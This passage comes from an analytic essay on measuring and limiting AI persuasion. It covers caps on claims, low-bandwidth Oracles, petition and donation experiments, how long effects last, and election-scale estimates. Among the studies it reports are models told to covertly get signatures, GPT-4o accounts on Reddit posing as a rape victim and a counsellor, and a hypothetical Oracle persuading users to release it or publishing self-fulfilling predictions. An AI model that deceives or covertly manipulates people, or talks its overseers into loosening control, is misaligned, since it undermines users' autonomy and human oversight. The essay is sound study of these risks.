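People can also change their answers after very little text. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for either the right or the wrong answer, in about 70 words per question. When it argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 55.1%, compared with 70.2% among people who took the quiz alone. People probably hold views on trivia less firmly than views on policy, but 70 words is only a fifth of what the throttled AI wrote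 in a conversation.

### Counting claims

Factual claims might be a better meter than words. Hackenburg and colleagues counted checkable claims automatically, as in the Levers study. The normal AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the throttled AI about 12. The researchers propose that this difference accounts for much of the AI's lead over humans.

Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Throttling the AI lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much people had learned by about 11.8 points each. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell less, by 6.8 and 6.4 points. People rated the throttled AI 7.5 points more human-like, so it didn't become less persuasive by seeming more like a machine.

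The researchers then compared 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or an AI model in one of the first two experiments. They plotted each condition's average persuasive effect against its average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling is an equal step. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation in effect between conditions (an R² of 0.89). When they counted only accurate claims, the figure was 75%.

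Claim counts predicted the average persuasion in each condition very well (R² = 0.89), but they would be much worse at predicting the result of a single conversation. The averages ranged from 4.7 points for random survey workers to about 14 for the AI, while one person's rating can easily vary by 15 points without any persuasion, under the previous section's assumptions. Claim counts could therefore explain only a few percent of the variation between conversations.

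The comparison also rests on only thirteen conditions. Under a standard approximation that treats the conditions as independent, an R² of 0.89 is compatible with a true value from about 0.67 to 0.97, and an R² of 0.75 with one from about 0.36 to 0.92. The difference between the two R² values is therefore weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. Better evidence comes from the individual conversations, where accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

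A correlation can't show that the claims caused the persuasion, either. Someone who knows a subject well makes more claims, but probably also chooses better arguments. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues partly addressed this by randomly assigning the models' instructions, but an instruction to use more facts can also change a reply in other ways. The throttle has the same weakness because it changed words, delay and claims together.

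One comparison within the expert study doesn't fit the claims explanation well. The coached debaters' claims rose by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. The throttled AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Cutting the AI from 37 claims to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At that rate, the throttled AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 3 or 4 points. The debaters may have chosen their claims better, or the throttle may have harmed the AI in some way besides reducing its claims.

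Confident language is another possible measure. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's advantage over humans in the quiz was linked to its use of words like "completely" and "totally", while the link with word count was not robust. But in the expert study, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. When Hackenburg and colleagues considered words and claims together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

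The researchers offer three possible reasons why more claims might persuade more:

- Each claim adds a little to the effect.
- More claims make it likelier that the listener hears the argument that suits him best.
- People take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, but a cap on claims would work differently under each. If every claim adds a little persuasion, fewer claims should reliably persuade less. If extra claims help the AI find the one argument that works on a particular person, a model that is better at choosing arguments could persuade just as well within the cap. And if people are impressed by the number of claims, a smaller number may impress them once all chatbots make fewer.

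### What a cap on claims would cost

If a regulator accepted claims as the best available meter and capped them at 6 per conversation, the AI would still have an effect of about 7 points, assuming the effect falls by 2.6 points each time the number of claims is halved. Reducing the effect to zero would require a limit below one claim per conversation. These estimates extrapolate well beyond what anyone has tested with AI, and they may overstate how much a cap would reduce the effect, since the coached debaters moved people by 9.7 points with about 4.6 claims.

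Such a cap would also restrict accurate, detailed advice more than simple deception. An accurate comparison of two pension funds has to cover fees, past returns, transfer charges and any guaranteed income for both funds, which could easily take more than a dozen claims, while the lie that the offer closes at midnight takes only one. A chatbot limited to six claims could also use all of them to describe the new fund's advantages, then use the limit as an excuse for leaving out the old fund's guarantee.

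The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, sees the claims result as good news about human reasonableness. He argues that if persuasion requires evidence, then what can reasonably be claimed limits what people will believe. This is a serious objection to capping claims, but it holds only if false claims persuade less than true ones. Participants in the expert study were bad at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with feeling they had learned a lot as accurate ones. Checking the claims would address this problem more directly than counting them.

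### How much one bit can do

A stricter cap would limit the AI to a few fixed answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an "Oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. They worry that a very capable Oracle might talk its users into releasing it. Their "low-bandwidth" Oracle chooses from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, which is one bit of information.

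A manipulative speech is hard to fit into one bit, so the design has a good chance of achieving its purpose. But a limit on bits doesn't limit the consequences of an answer. With b bits, a system can choose among 2^b answers, regardless of how much depends on the choice.

Suppose the manager of a pension fund owns £1 billion of shares in one company and asks an Oracle whether to "sell" or "hold". The shares are about to lose 40% of their value, so following "hold" would lose the fund £400 million that following "sell" would save. A saver with £1,000 in the same shares could ask the same question and get the same one-bit answer, with £400 at stake. The stakes differ because of what the two askers do with the answer, which a meter on the Oracle's output can't measure.

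Some answers also help to make themselves true. If thousands of investors follow the Oracle and it answers "sell", the price may fall because of the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an Oracle with a lot of freedom in its phrasing may choose words that make a prediction self-fulfilling. Limiting the Oracle to a one-bit answer removes that freedom, but a plain "sell" can still push the price down.

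A toy example from Armstrong and O'Rourke shows how strong this effect could be. In it, a company's profit is 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of whatever the Oracle publicly predicts. If the company would have made 6 and the Oracle predicts 6, the company makes 7.8. An Oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to predict 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Publishing that single number would raise profit by 75%, from 6 to 10.5, and a fact-checker would find no error because the prediction would be accurate.

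Armstrong and O'Rourke are aware of this problem and advise against questions where an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. They also warn that even if 5 bits are safe, two 5-bit answers may combine into a dangerous 10-bit message, so each answer should be checked before the next question. The safety of their method therefore comes largely from people vetting the questions and answers in advance. A general chatbot has no list of vetted questions and answers, and its users ask about whatever they like.

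A cap on words, claims or speed could still be useful where an AI holds long text conversations about politics. In the one experiment that tested a cap with expert humans for comparison, it reduced the average effect on attitudes, which was 14 points, by about 4 points. But a lower average effect on attitudes doesn't limit how much a short message can influence one person or a decision that affects many.

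## Whether the effect reaches behaviour, and how long it lasts

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's opinions a few minutes after the conversation. An influence budget would have to protect people over months, and largely from being persuaded into actions such as sending money, signing a contract or voting. Researchers have begun to measure both actions and lasting effects, and neither can simply be inferred from the opinions people give right after the chat.

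### Getting people to sign

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with UK adults, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. The experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, because some took part in both. Each participant received one of eight real petitions at random, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and then chatted with a model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing this aim. In the control group, it discussed topics such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

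The researchers counted a participant who said yes only if she also opened the petition page, entered her first name, surname and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and clicked the button. She could give up at any point. The researchers did not store the details, so they presumably couldn't check for false names, and some people may have signed because it felt like part of a paid task. Still, giving a campaign group your email address is a more serious commitment than moving a slider.

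The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 in March. The models, the instructions and some of the petitions changed in between, so the larger effect in March doesn't show that AI became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments, including face-to-face canvassing, and found effects that were comparable to these and in many cases larger, though the experiments varied a lot.

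The September experiment also measured other actions. Participants could give part of a bonus of 50p to £4 to the organisation, and those in the treatment group gave 8p more. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the organisation when they could have switched it to another charity. Participants could also raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, but the treatment added only 2.3 clicks, and this effect was not statistically significant when the researchers excluded the petition on child poverty. The AI seems to have been less effective at persuading people to do tedious work than to give a quick signature, though the comparison is loose because the units differ.

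### Why attitude points don't convert into signatures

If a conversation gets people to sign a petition by making them more favourable to the cause, the versions that change attitudes most should also produce the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues checked this across the 15 conditions of the September experiment, which combined five models with three types of instruction. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the March experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

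Fifteen conditions are too few to rule out a link. The standard formula for a correlation's uncertainty gives a range from −0.47 to 0.55 in September and from −0.60 to 0.79 in March, so a moderate link would fit both results. Signing also varied little between strategies, which left little variation for attitudes to predict. In March, the weakest strategy raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7.

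Other results from the same experiments are more convincing. In September, how much participants said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the effects on support, but at −0.15 with the effects on signing. Fifteen conditions were therefore enough to reveal a strong link with attitudes, yet none appeared with signing.

The models' instructions also affected attitudes and signing differently. In September, models told to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, while those given various other persuasive instructions raised it by 0.07. But signing rose by 12 percentage points with the information and by 13 with the other instructions. In March, giving information about the issue was again among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of the eight strategies for getting signatures. Getting people to make a concrete plan for when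 and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

The correlations compare the averages of whole conditions, so they don't rule out a link between attitudes and behaviour in individuals. Someone whom the chatbot wins over may well become more likely to sign. Ajzen and Fishbein's old finding that attitudes predict behaviour well only when the two match closely may also explain part of the gap, since supporting a petition against facial recognition differs slightly from wanting to put your name and email address on it.

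### Winning over opponents and mobilising supporters

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among participants who had not clearly supported their petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. A robustness check suggested that this difference was not just because supporters were already near the top of the attitude scale.

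Attitude measures miss this kind of influence. A woman who rates a petition 7 out of 7 before and after the chat shows no change in attitude, even if she signed because of the chatbot. In the pension example, a chatbot could persuade someone who already prefers the new fund to sign the transfer form that evening, before he has asked his family.

Elections show a similar split, though less consistently. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked people before the 2024 US presidential election how likely they were to vote. A pro-Trump model raised the stated likelihood among Trump supporters by 2.64 points on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Harris model raised it among Harris supporters by 2.37 points. Neither model had a clear effect on the other candidate's supporters. At least half of the supporters on each side had already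 said 100 and could not go higher, so the effect was larger among the rest.

In Canada, the same team found no significant overall increase among either candidate's supporters when the models argued normally. In Poland, they found a significant increase among Rafał Trzaskowski's supporters but not Karol Nawrocki's. A commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describes the chatbots as better at persuading opponents than at mobilising supporters.

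All of these election results concern what people said they would do. David Rand, a senior author of the election study, told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. The petition experiments are a reason to take his warning seriously.

### Donations to Save the Children

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behaviour in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a chat, the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain concretely what a donation achieves. Others talked to one of 18 professional canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The control group chatted about a non-political topic.

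The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The difference was 14.7p of the £1 bonus (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The AI persuaded 6 more people in every hundred to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 12.9p more on average.

The result shows that AI can persuade people to donate real money, though only a small amount. The participants had only just been promised the £1, whereas the firm's actual donors gave an average of about £36 each of their own money. Canvassers also normally rely on voice, face and physical presence, which a text chat lacks. It is unclear whether the AI would have the same lead when asking for a monthly direct debit.

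These experiments mean that an influence budget has to count attitude change and actions separately. In the September petition experiment, the information prompt produced about 6 extra signatures per hundred people for each 0.1 standard deviation increase in support, while the other prompts produced about 19. A cap of 0.1 standard deviations on attitude change would have ruled out the information prompt and allowed the others, even though the others got slightly more signatures.

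A regulator could keep a separate total for actions, but those have no common unit either. Somebody would have to decide how many signatures, or how much money, should count as much as one vote. The companies involved would also have different information. A pension provider knows who has signed a transfer form, but the company whose chatbot recommended the transfer may never find out.

### What is left after a month

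Follow-up surveys of AI persuasion are rare, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the field. Those that exist usually show that much of the effect is gone within weeks.

In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained, or roughly 3 to 4 of the original 9 points. The AFP report in Vanguard, citing Rand, who also worked on the study, gives the British figure as around half, which is higher than the paper's own numbers.

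According to the same report, one-third of the effect remained in the United States, which matches the headline result of Lin and colleagues. But they got that figure by using each person's change right after the conversation to predict her change more than a month later, not by comparing the groups at the follow-up. The slope was 0.34, so someone who moved 10 points at first was, on average, 3.4 points further from her starting position at the follow-up than someone who hadn't moved.

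Lin and colleagues chose this method because it detects lasting effects with fewer people, and in their simulations the slope matched the true retention. But they simulated people's first two answers without random error. Real answers contain such error, which can look like a lasting effect. Suppose nobody persuades a woman and her preference stays at 60, but she carelessly puts 55 the first time, then 60 on both later occasions. Her answers would show a five-point change that lasted in full.

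Lin and colleagues adjust for the first answer, but the slope could still be positive if nobody were persuaded. With no persuasion and a correlation of 0.8 between any two of a person's three answers, it would be 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. Their slope of 0.34 is therefore weak evidence that a third of the persuasion survived.

Comparing the groups directly avoids this problem. By this measure, 26% of the original effect on candidate preference remained, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The immediate effect was only two or three points, and a quarter of that is very hard to detect. The results for intended votes show how noisy the follow-up was. The effect on intentions to vote for Harris hardly changed, from 3.06 people in a hundred to 2.97, while the effect on intentions to vote for Trump fell from 2.22 to 0.04.

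Conversations about conspiracy theories seem to have had more durable effects. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), found that belief fell by about a fifth and that the effect had not faded two months later. This might be because people hear arguments about candidates and policies every day, but seldom hear anything new about a conspiracy theory they have just dropped. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports effects still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people returned for the follow-up, so its estimate of how much remained is rough.

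The effects of human persuasion also vary in how long they last. Gerber and colleagues (2011) randomly varied the timing and volume of television advertising during a 2006 campaign for governor and found strong effects that soon disappeared. But Broockman and Kalla (2016) found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. How long an effect lasts evidently depends on the subject and the kind of conversation, so a figure from one experiment may not apply to another.

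### What is left after ten months

The longest follow-up of AI persuasion took place in September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the expert study. Of the 4,055 people who had discussed a policy, 2,782 rated it again five to ten months later, with a median of ten months.

Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so about 14% of it was left. If we treat the 12.9 as exact, the interval for that share is wide, from 3% to 26%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues had registered their main analyses in advance, but not this one.

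Politeness is unlikely to explain the small effect that remained after ten months, since few participants would still be trying to please the researchers on a survey that doesn't repeat the arguments. But the follow-up doesn't show whether politeness contributed to the part that disappeared. If it accounted for 3 of the original 12.9 points, the real effect was 9.9 points and 19% of it remained.

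The AI's effect kept at least as large a share of its initial size as the humans' did. If the AI's long, quick messages had crowded out counterarguments, its effect should have faded faster than theirs, because earlier research suggests that opinions formed with little thought are less stable.

About four and a half months after the donation experiment, participants received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. But Save the Children still had the original donations, which shows that the result of an action can outlast the attitude behind it. Similarly, a user who is persuaded for only one evening may sign a pension transfer that evening. A budget for actions would therefore have to count them when they happen, regardless of how much people remember later.

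### One half-life does not fit

If persuasion decayed at a constant rate, a regulator could measure the effect once, after a month, and calculate the rest. If 40% of the effect remained after one month, 16% would remain after two months and 6.4% after three. After ten months, about 0.01% (0.4¹⁰) would remain, and an effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point.

The observed 14% is more than a thousand times what a constant rate of decay predicts. Some participants answered after only five months, but even for them a constant rate predicts 1%, which is below the bottom of the interval. A constant rate that leaves 14% after ten months would also leave 82% after one, about twice what the Levers study measured.

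One explanation is that part of an effect fades quickly and the rest stays. If 14% of the effect is permanent and 30% of the remainder survives each month, then 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten. Another explanation is that forgetting gradually slows down. With the curve (1 + t)^−1.32, where t is the number of months, 40% is left after one month and 4% after ten, which is also inside the interval. The two curves differ much more after two years, when 14% would be left on the first and 1.4% on the second.

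Both curves may be misleading because they combine results from different studies. The Levers follow-up covered conversations with GPT-4o, while the expert study used mostly newer models, longer conversations and ten policies that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Perhaps the expert study's conversations had a more lasting effect from the start. Only repeated surveys of the same people, say after one month, six months and two years, could show the shape of the curve, and a company that waited for the results would probably have replaced the model by then.

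### If the conversations continue

Many people talk with a chatbot every week, so a single conversation is an odd unit for a budget. Suppose each conversation on a subject adds e points, and a share r of the accumulated effect is left when the next one begins. After two conversations the effect is e + re, after three it is e + re + r²e, and if this continues the total approaches

e/(1 − r)

The table shows the result for conversations that each add 10 points, assuming 40% of the effect remains after a month and the decay is constant.

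| Frequency | Share left at the next conversation | Level the total approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 40% | 17 points |
| Weekly | 81% | 52 points |
| Daily | 97% | 332 points |

The total from daily conversations would exceed the 100-point scale. Even the effect of monthly conversations is hard to plan for if part of it is permanent. If that part is 14%, as in the two-part curve, each conversation would permanently add 1.4 points. After a year, the total would be about 29 points instead of 17, and it would keep rising. A regulator can't tell from a one-month follow-up which total to expect, because under both assumptions 40% of the effect remains at that point.

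The effects of repeated conversations may not simply add up. A second conversation may repeat arguments that the user has already heard, and users may become wary. In the quiz experiment that Schoenegger and colleagues report in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's persuasive advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each further question. People who had noticed the model arguing for a wrong answer followed its advice much less afterwards, but noticing a human do so made no significant difference. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could learn which arguments work on a particular user, and its later conversations might then have larger effects.

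*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,523 people had chats on about four political topics each. The researchers tested whether earlier persuasive chats changed the effect of later ones and found no clear sign that they did. Their interval for how much each earlier chat multiplied the effect, measured as an odds ratio, runs from 0.91 to 1.21. Over three earlier chats, that would range from a 25% reduction to a 77% increase. Because the topics changed from chat to chat, the experiment could show whether people get tired of a persuader or used to it, but not whether repeated arguments for the same view build up.

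The closest thing to a test of that is an Italian study, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), which published the conversations of 770 adults. Each participant talked with one model about one subject (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original arguments.

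However, these data can't test the formula. Everyone talked with one of four models about the assigned subject, so there is no control group to show how opinions would have changed without the conversations. Participants also judged their own change after each session instead of rating the same statement before and after. And the models had instructions to point out fallacies in people's arguments rather than to argue for a particular view.

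A proper test would randomly assign people to different numbers of conversations about the same policy and give a control group neutral chats on the same schedule. If effects add up and 40% of the effect remains after each month, monthly conversations that each add 10 points should produce a total effect of 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 16.2 after the fourth. Distinguishing 14 from 16.2 would take roughly 700 people per group, according to the sample-size formula used for single conversations.

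Keeping participants through repeated sessions is difficult. Carrillo and colleagues started with 2,644 registered users, of whom 814 completed four weekly sessions. If people who disliked being persuaded were among the first to leave, the results from those who stayed would make repeated persuasion look stronger than it is. Hackenburg and colleagues, who brought back more than two-thirds of their participants for a single survey, list repeated conversations among the topics that future research should test.

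## Adding up influence over many people

Worries about AI persuasion often concern elections, where the number of people influenced matters as much as how far each one moves. A rough estimate of a system's influence on an electorate multiplies four numbers:

people reached × share who engage × effect × retention

The people reached are everyone who is offered a conversation or has the assistant on their phone. The share who engage is the fraction of them who discuss the election with the assistant. The effect is the number of people per hundred who change their vote right after the conversation, and retention is the share of that effect left on election day.

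The two made-up examples below each involve 10 million voters and assume 40% retention, roughly what the Levers study found after a month. In the first, a campaign invites every voter to chat with a bot that argues for its candidate. In the second, voters use a general assistant that is not instructed to persuade anyone, but whose answers slightly favour one candidate.

| | Illustration 1: campaign bot | Illustration 2: general assistant |
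|---|---|---|
| Voters within reach | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who engage | 1% | 50% |
| Voters who talk with it | 100,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Effect | 10 pp | 1 pp |
| Votes changed at first | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Votes still changed on election day | 4,000 | 20,000 |

The bot is ten times as persuasive as the assistant but gains only a fifth as many votes, because the assistant talks with fifty times as many people. Better arguments can't fully make up for low uptake. Even if the bot permanently converted everyone who talked with it, it would gain only 100,000 votes. The assistant would gain as many with an effect of 5 percentage points and the same 40% retention.

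The figures in both illustrations are probably too high. The US election experiment by Lin and colleagues shifted voting intentions by only 2 or 3 people in a hundred. At that rate, the campaign bot would gain only about 1,000 votes. The assistant's figure assumes that half of all voters discuss the election with it.

The multiplication also assumes that the people who engage are about as persuadable as the average experimental participant. Scientific American reported that in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, people who knew less about politics were the most persuadable. Such people may also be the least likely to accept an invitation to a political chat. Suppose the effect is 15 points for the half of the electorate that ignores politics and 5 points for the half that follows it, for an average of 10. If four out of five people who talk with the bot follow politics, the average effect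 among them is only 7 points, and the bot gains 2,800 votes instead of 4,000.

### Who talks with a political chatbot

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested how many people would talk with a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements on Meta inviting people to talk with one. The first campaign, which offered no payment, cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message.

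The second campaign offered $1 per conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two. The reported figure that 73 of about 8,000 people accepted an offered political chat comes from this campaign. That is an uptake of 0.9%, even with the offer of payment. Chen and colleagues suspect that a political campaign would get even lower uptake, since people tend to respond more readily to a university.

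Text messages have done about as well. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 2 to 3 of every thousand voters contacted. But an hour is a high bar, since a nine-minute chat was enough to persuade people in the Levers study.

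General assistants already have a large audience. At least 700 million people a week use the leading AI systems, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of their conversations presumably aren't about elections, but some are. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK about the week before the 2024 general election. As many as 32% of chatbot users, and 13% of all eligible voters, had used conversational AI to look for political information relevant to their vote.

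That is far below the 50% in the second illustration, but about fifteen times the uptake of the $1 offer. With 13% uptake and a 1-point effect, the general assistant would still gain 5,200 votes, more than the campaign bot.

Some campaigns now try to reach voters through chatbots' answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes CampSight, a tool built by a team at Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office. It shows candidates how chatbots answer voters' questions about them. When a candidate for a transit board near Denver used it, the chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. He got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that the site would list the race. A candidate who improves an assistant's answers this way reaches people who have already decided to ask, without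 paying for their attention.

### What a persuaded voter costs

*Tailored Truths* (2025), an experiment on AI debaters that personalise their arguments and invent statistics, estimates that debating everyone in a US town of 50,000 would cost around $50, or a tenth of a cent per person. This assumes that they can all be reached online. In the unpaid Meta campaign, each conversation cost $3.68, of which only 5 cents went on running the model. At that price, conversations with the whole town would cost $184,000, even if every resident agreed to talk.

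Chen and colleagues used their advertising results to compare chatbots with conventional campaigning. In their first survey experiment, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for lower college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 people in a hundred. After five weeks, the increase had shrunk to about 5 in a hundred. The researchers counted these 5 as persuaded voters and divided the cost of contact by the effect to get the cost per persuaded voter.

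| Route | Cost per contact | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper almost entirely because Chen and colleagues assumed that the video would keep only 1% of its survey effect in real life, and did not reduce the chatbots' effect at all. They reduced the video's effect because people in a survey have to watch it, whereas people on YouTube may look away. They asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain, and the median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns often have very small effects.

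If Chen and colleagues had used the experts' median, the video would have cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. The video becomes the cheapest option once it keeps slightly more than 2% of its survey effect. They acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' real-world effect, since the transcripts showed that people from the survey panel engaged more willingly than people reached through Meta. Although the study provides good evidence that getting people's attention is expensive, its evidence that chatbots are cheaper than advertisements is weak.

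The $53 figure also depends on what counts as a conversation. It includes people who wrote only one message. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two raises the figure to about $73.

Low uptake also limits the total. The survey panel has about 110,000 active users in the US, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would gain about 57,000, and a month of YouTube advertising that reached 42 million people would gain about 21,000. That is about 440 votes per million people shown the chatbot offer, compared with 500 per million shown the video. Even on assumptions that favour the chatbot, its much stronger effect on each participant only roughly makes up for the 99% of people who don't take part.

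Newer models have since improved the estimate for chatbots. In the 2026 study described earlier, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about one and a half times as effective as a short campaign video on the same fees question. If that advantage lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third. But newer models can still influence only people who agree to talk to them.

### The dispute over missing evidence

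Tadepalli argues that if AI were so persuasive, its effects would be visible outside experiments, and they are not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the 2026 midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, Democrats did better than predicted, by about four points in key races.

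Foreign influence operations don't seem to have done any better. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its tools covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread, which means none gained traction with a real audience. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy because participants have volunteered their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default. Simon also considers persuasiveness the easy part. He thinks getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing an opinion they already hold is even harder.

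The figures on uptake support both of them. The election results are less informative. AI-generated advertisements differ from conversations, which worked clearly better than written messages in the Levers study. The effects would also be too small to show up in election results. The general assistant in the second illustration changes 20,000 of 10 million votes. If all 20,000 switch from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points, which is a tenth of the polling error that Tadepalli cites.

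Another reason polls would miss gradual influence is that comparing them with results can detect only late changes. If an assistant shifted opinion slowly over a year, the polls would shift along with it, and the final result would not be a surprise.

Still, the results are evidence against the most dramatic claims. An assistant that moved half the electorate by 10 points, with 40% of the effect left on election day, would change the margin by 4 points. Nobody could attribute such a swing to AI from the result alone. But a technology that reliably produced it would soon have many paying customers, and the campaigns have acknowledged that their AI advertisements weren't very effective.

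Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense, which includes building relationships and capturing attention. He gives more weight to his impression of real-world effects than to lab experiments, and says he is moderately uncertain.

His article also describes one of the few tests outside a survey. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. The AI accounts changed minds more successfully than 98% of the forum's users. In an earlier OpenAI test, paid raters had placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile.

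The accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Their success shows that AI can persuade people outside the lab without their knowing that a machine is involved, at least when it doesn't have to win their attention. People who post on that forum have already asked for an argument.

Critics of Tadepalli and Simon can reply that everyday influence would be even harder to see. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the user sees a private conversation. Journalists and rival campaigns can complain about a misleading television advertisement, but they never see what a chatbot tells a voter.

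This is a good explanation of why the evidence could be missing, but it isn't evidence that the influence exists. If no possible observation could count against hidden influence, nobody would have a reason to believe in it. The conversations also aren't hidden from everyone. OpenAI evidently could inspect what the influence operations had asked ChatGPT to write, and researchers can test ordinary chatbot use directly.

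### Influence without an instruction to persuade

A system can change people's views even when nobody has told it to, as AI suggestions for social media posts did in an experiment mentioned earlier. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) describes an experiment of this kind that shows how it can happen. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an AI assistant that suggested text as they typed and that the researchers had configured to favour one side.

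The assistant's slant affected both what people wrote and the beliefs they reported in a survey afterwards, even though the assistant never argued with them or asked them to change their minds. But the researchers added the slant on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary writing assistants have one.

In *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter et al., 2024), 935 registered US voters discussed the presidential candidates with an ordinary model (Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4) over five exchanges. The researchers did not ask the models to persuade anyone. The Democratic candidate's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 percentage points before the conversations to 4.6 afterwards.

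Each switch between the two candidates moves the margin by two votes, so if switching explains the whole change, about 2 in 100 people switched on balance. That is twice the effect assumed in the second illustration. But the figure only compares answers before and after the chat, so it may include changes that the models didn't cause. The experiment also required participants to talk about the candidates, whereas someone who asks an assistant for a pasta recipe isn't exposed to that discussion.

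Anyone who controls a popular assistant could also deliberately slant its answers. Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that people increasingly rely on AI for political information and election advice, and that a malicious actor who gained control of such a system could use it for mass persuasion. Such an actor would have both a strong effect and a large audience. In terms of the illustrations, 50% uptake with a 10-point effect would gain 200,000 votes.

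### Where the sum misleads

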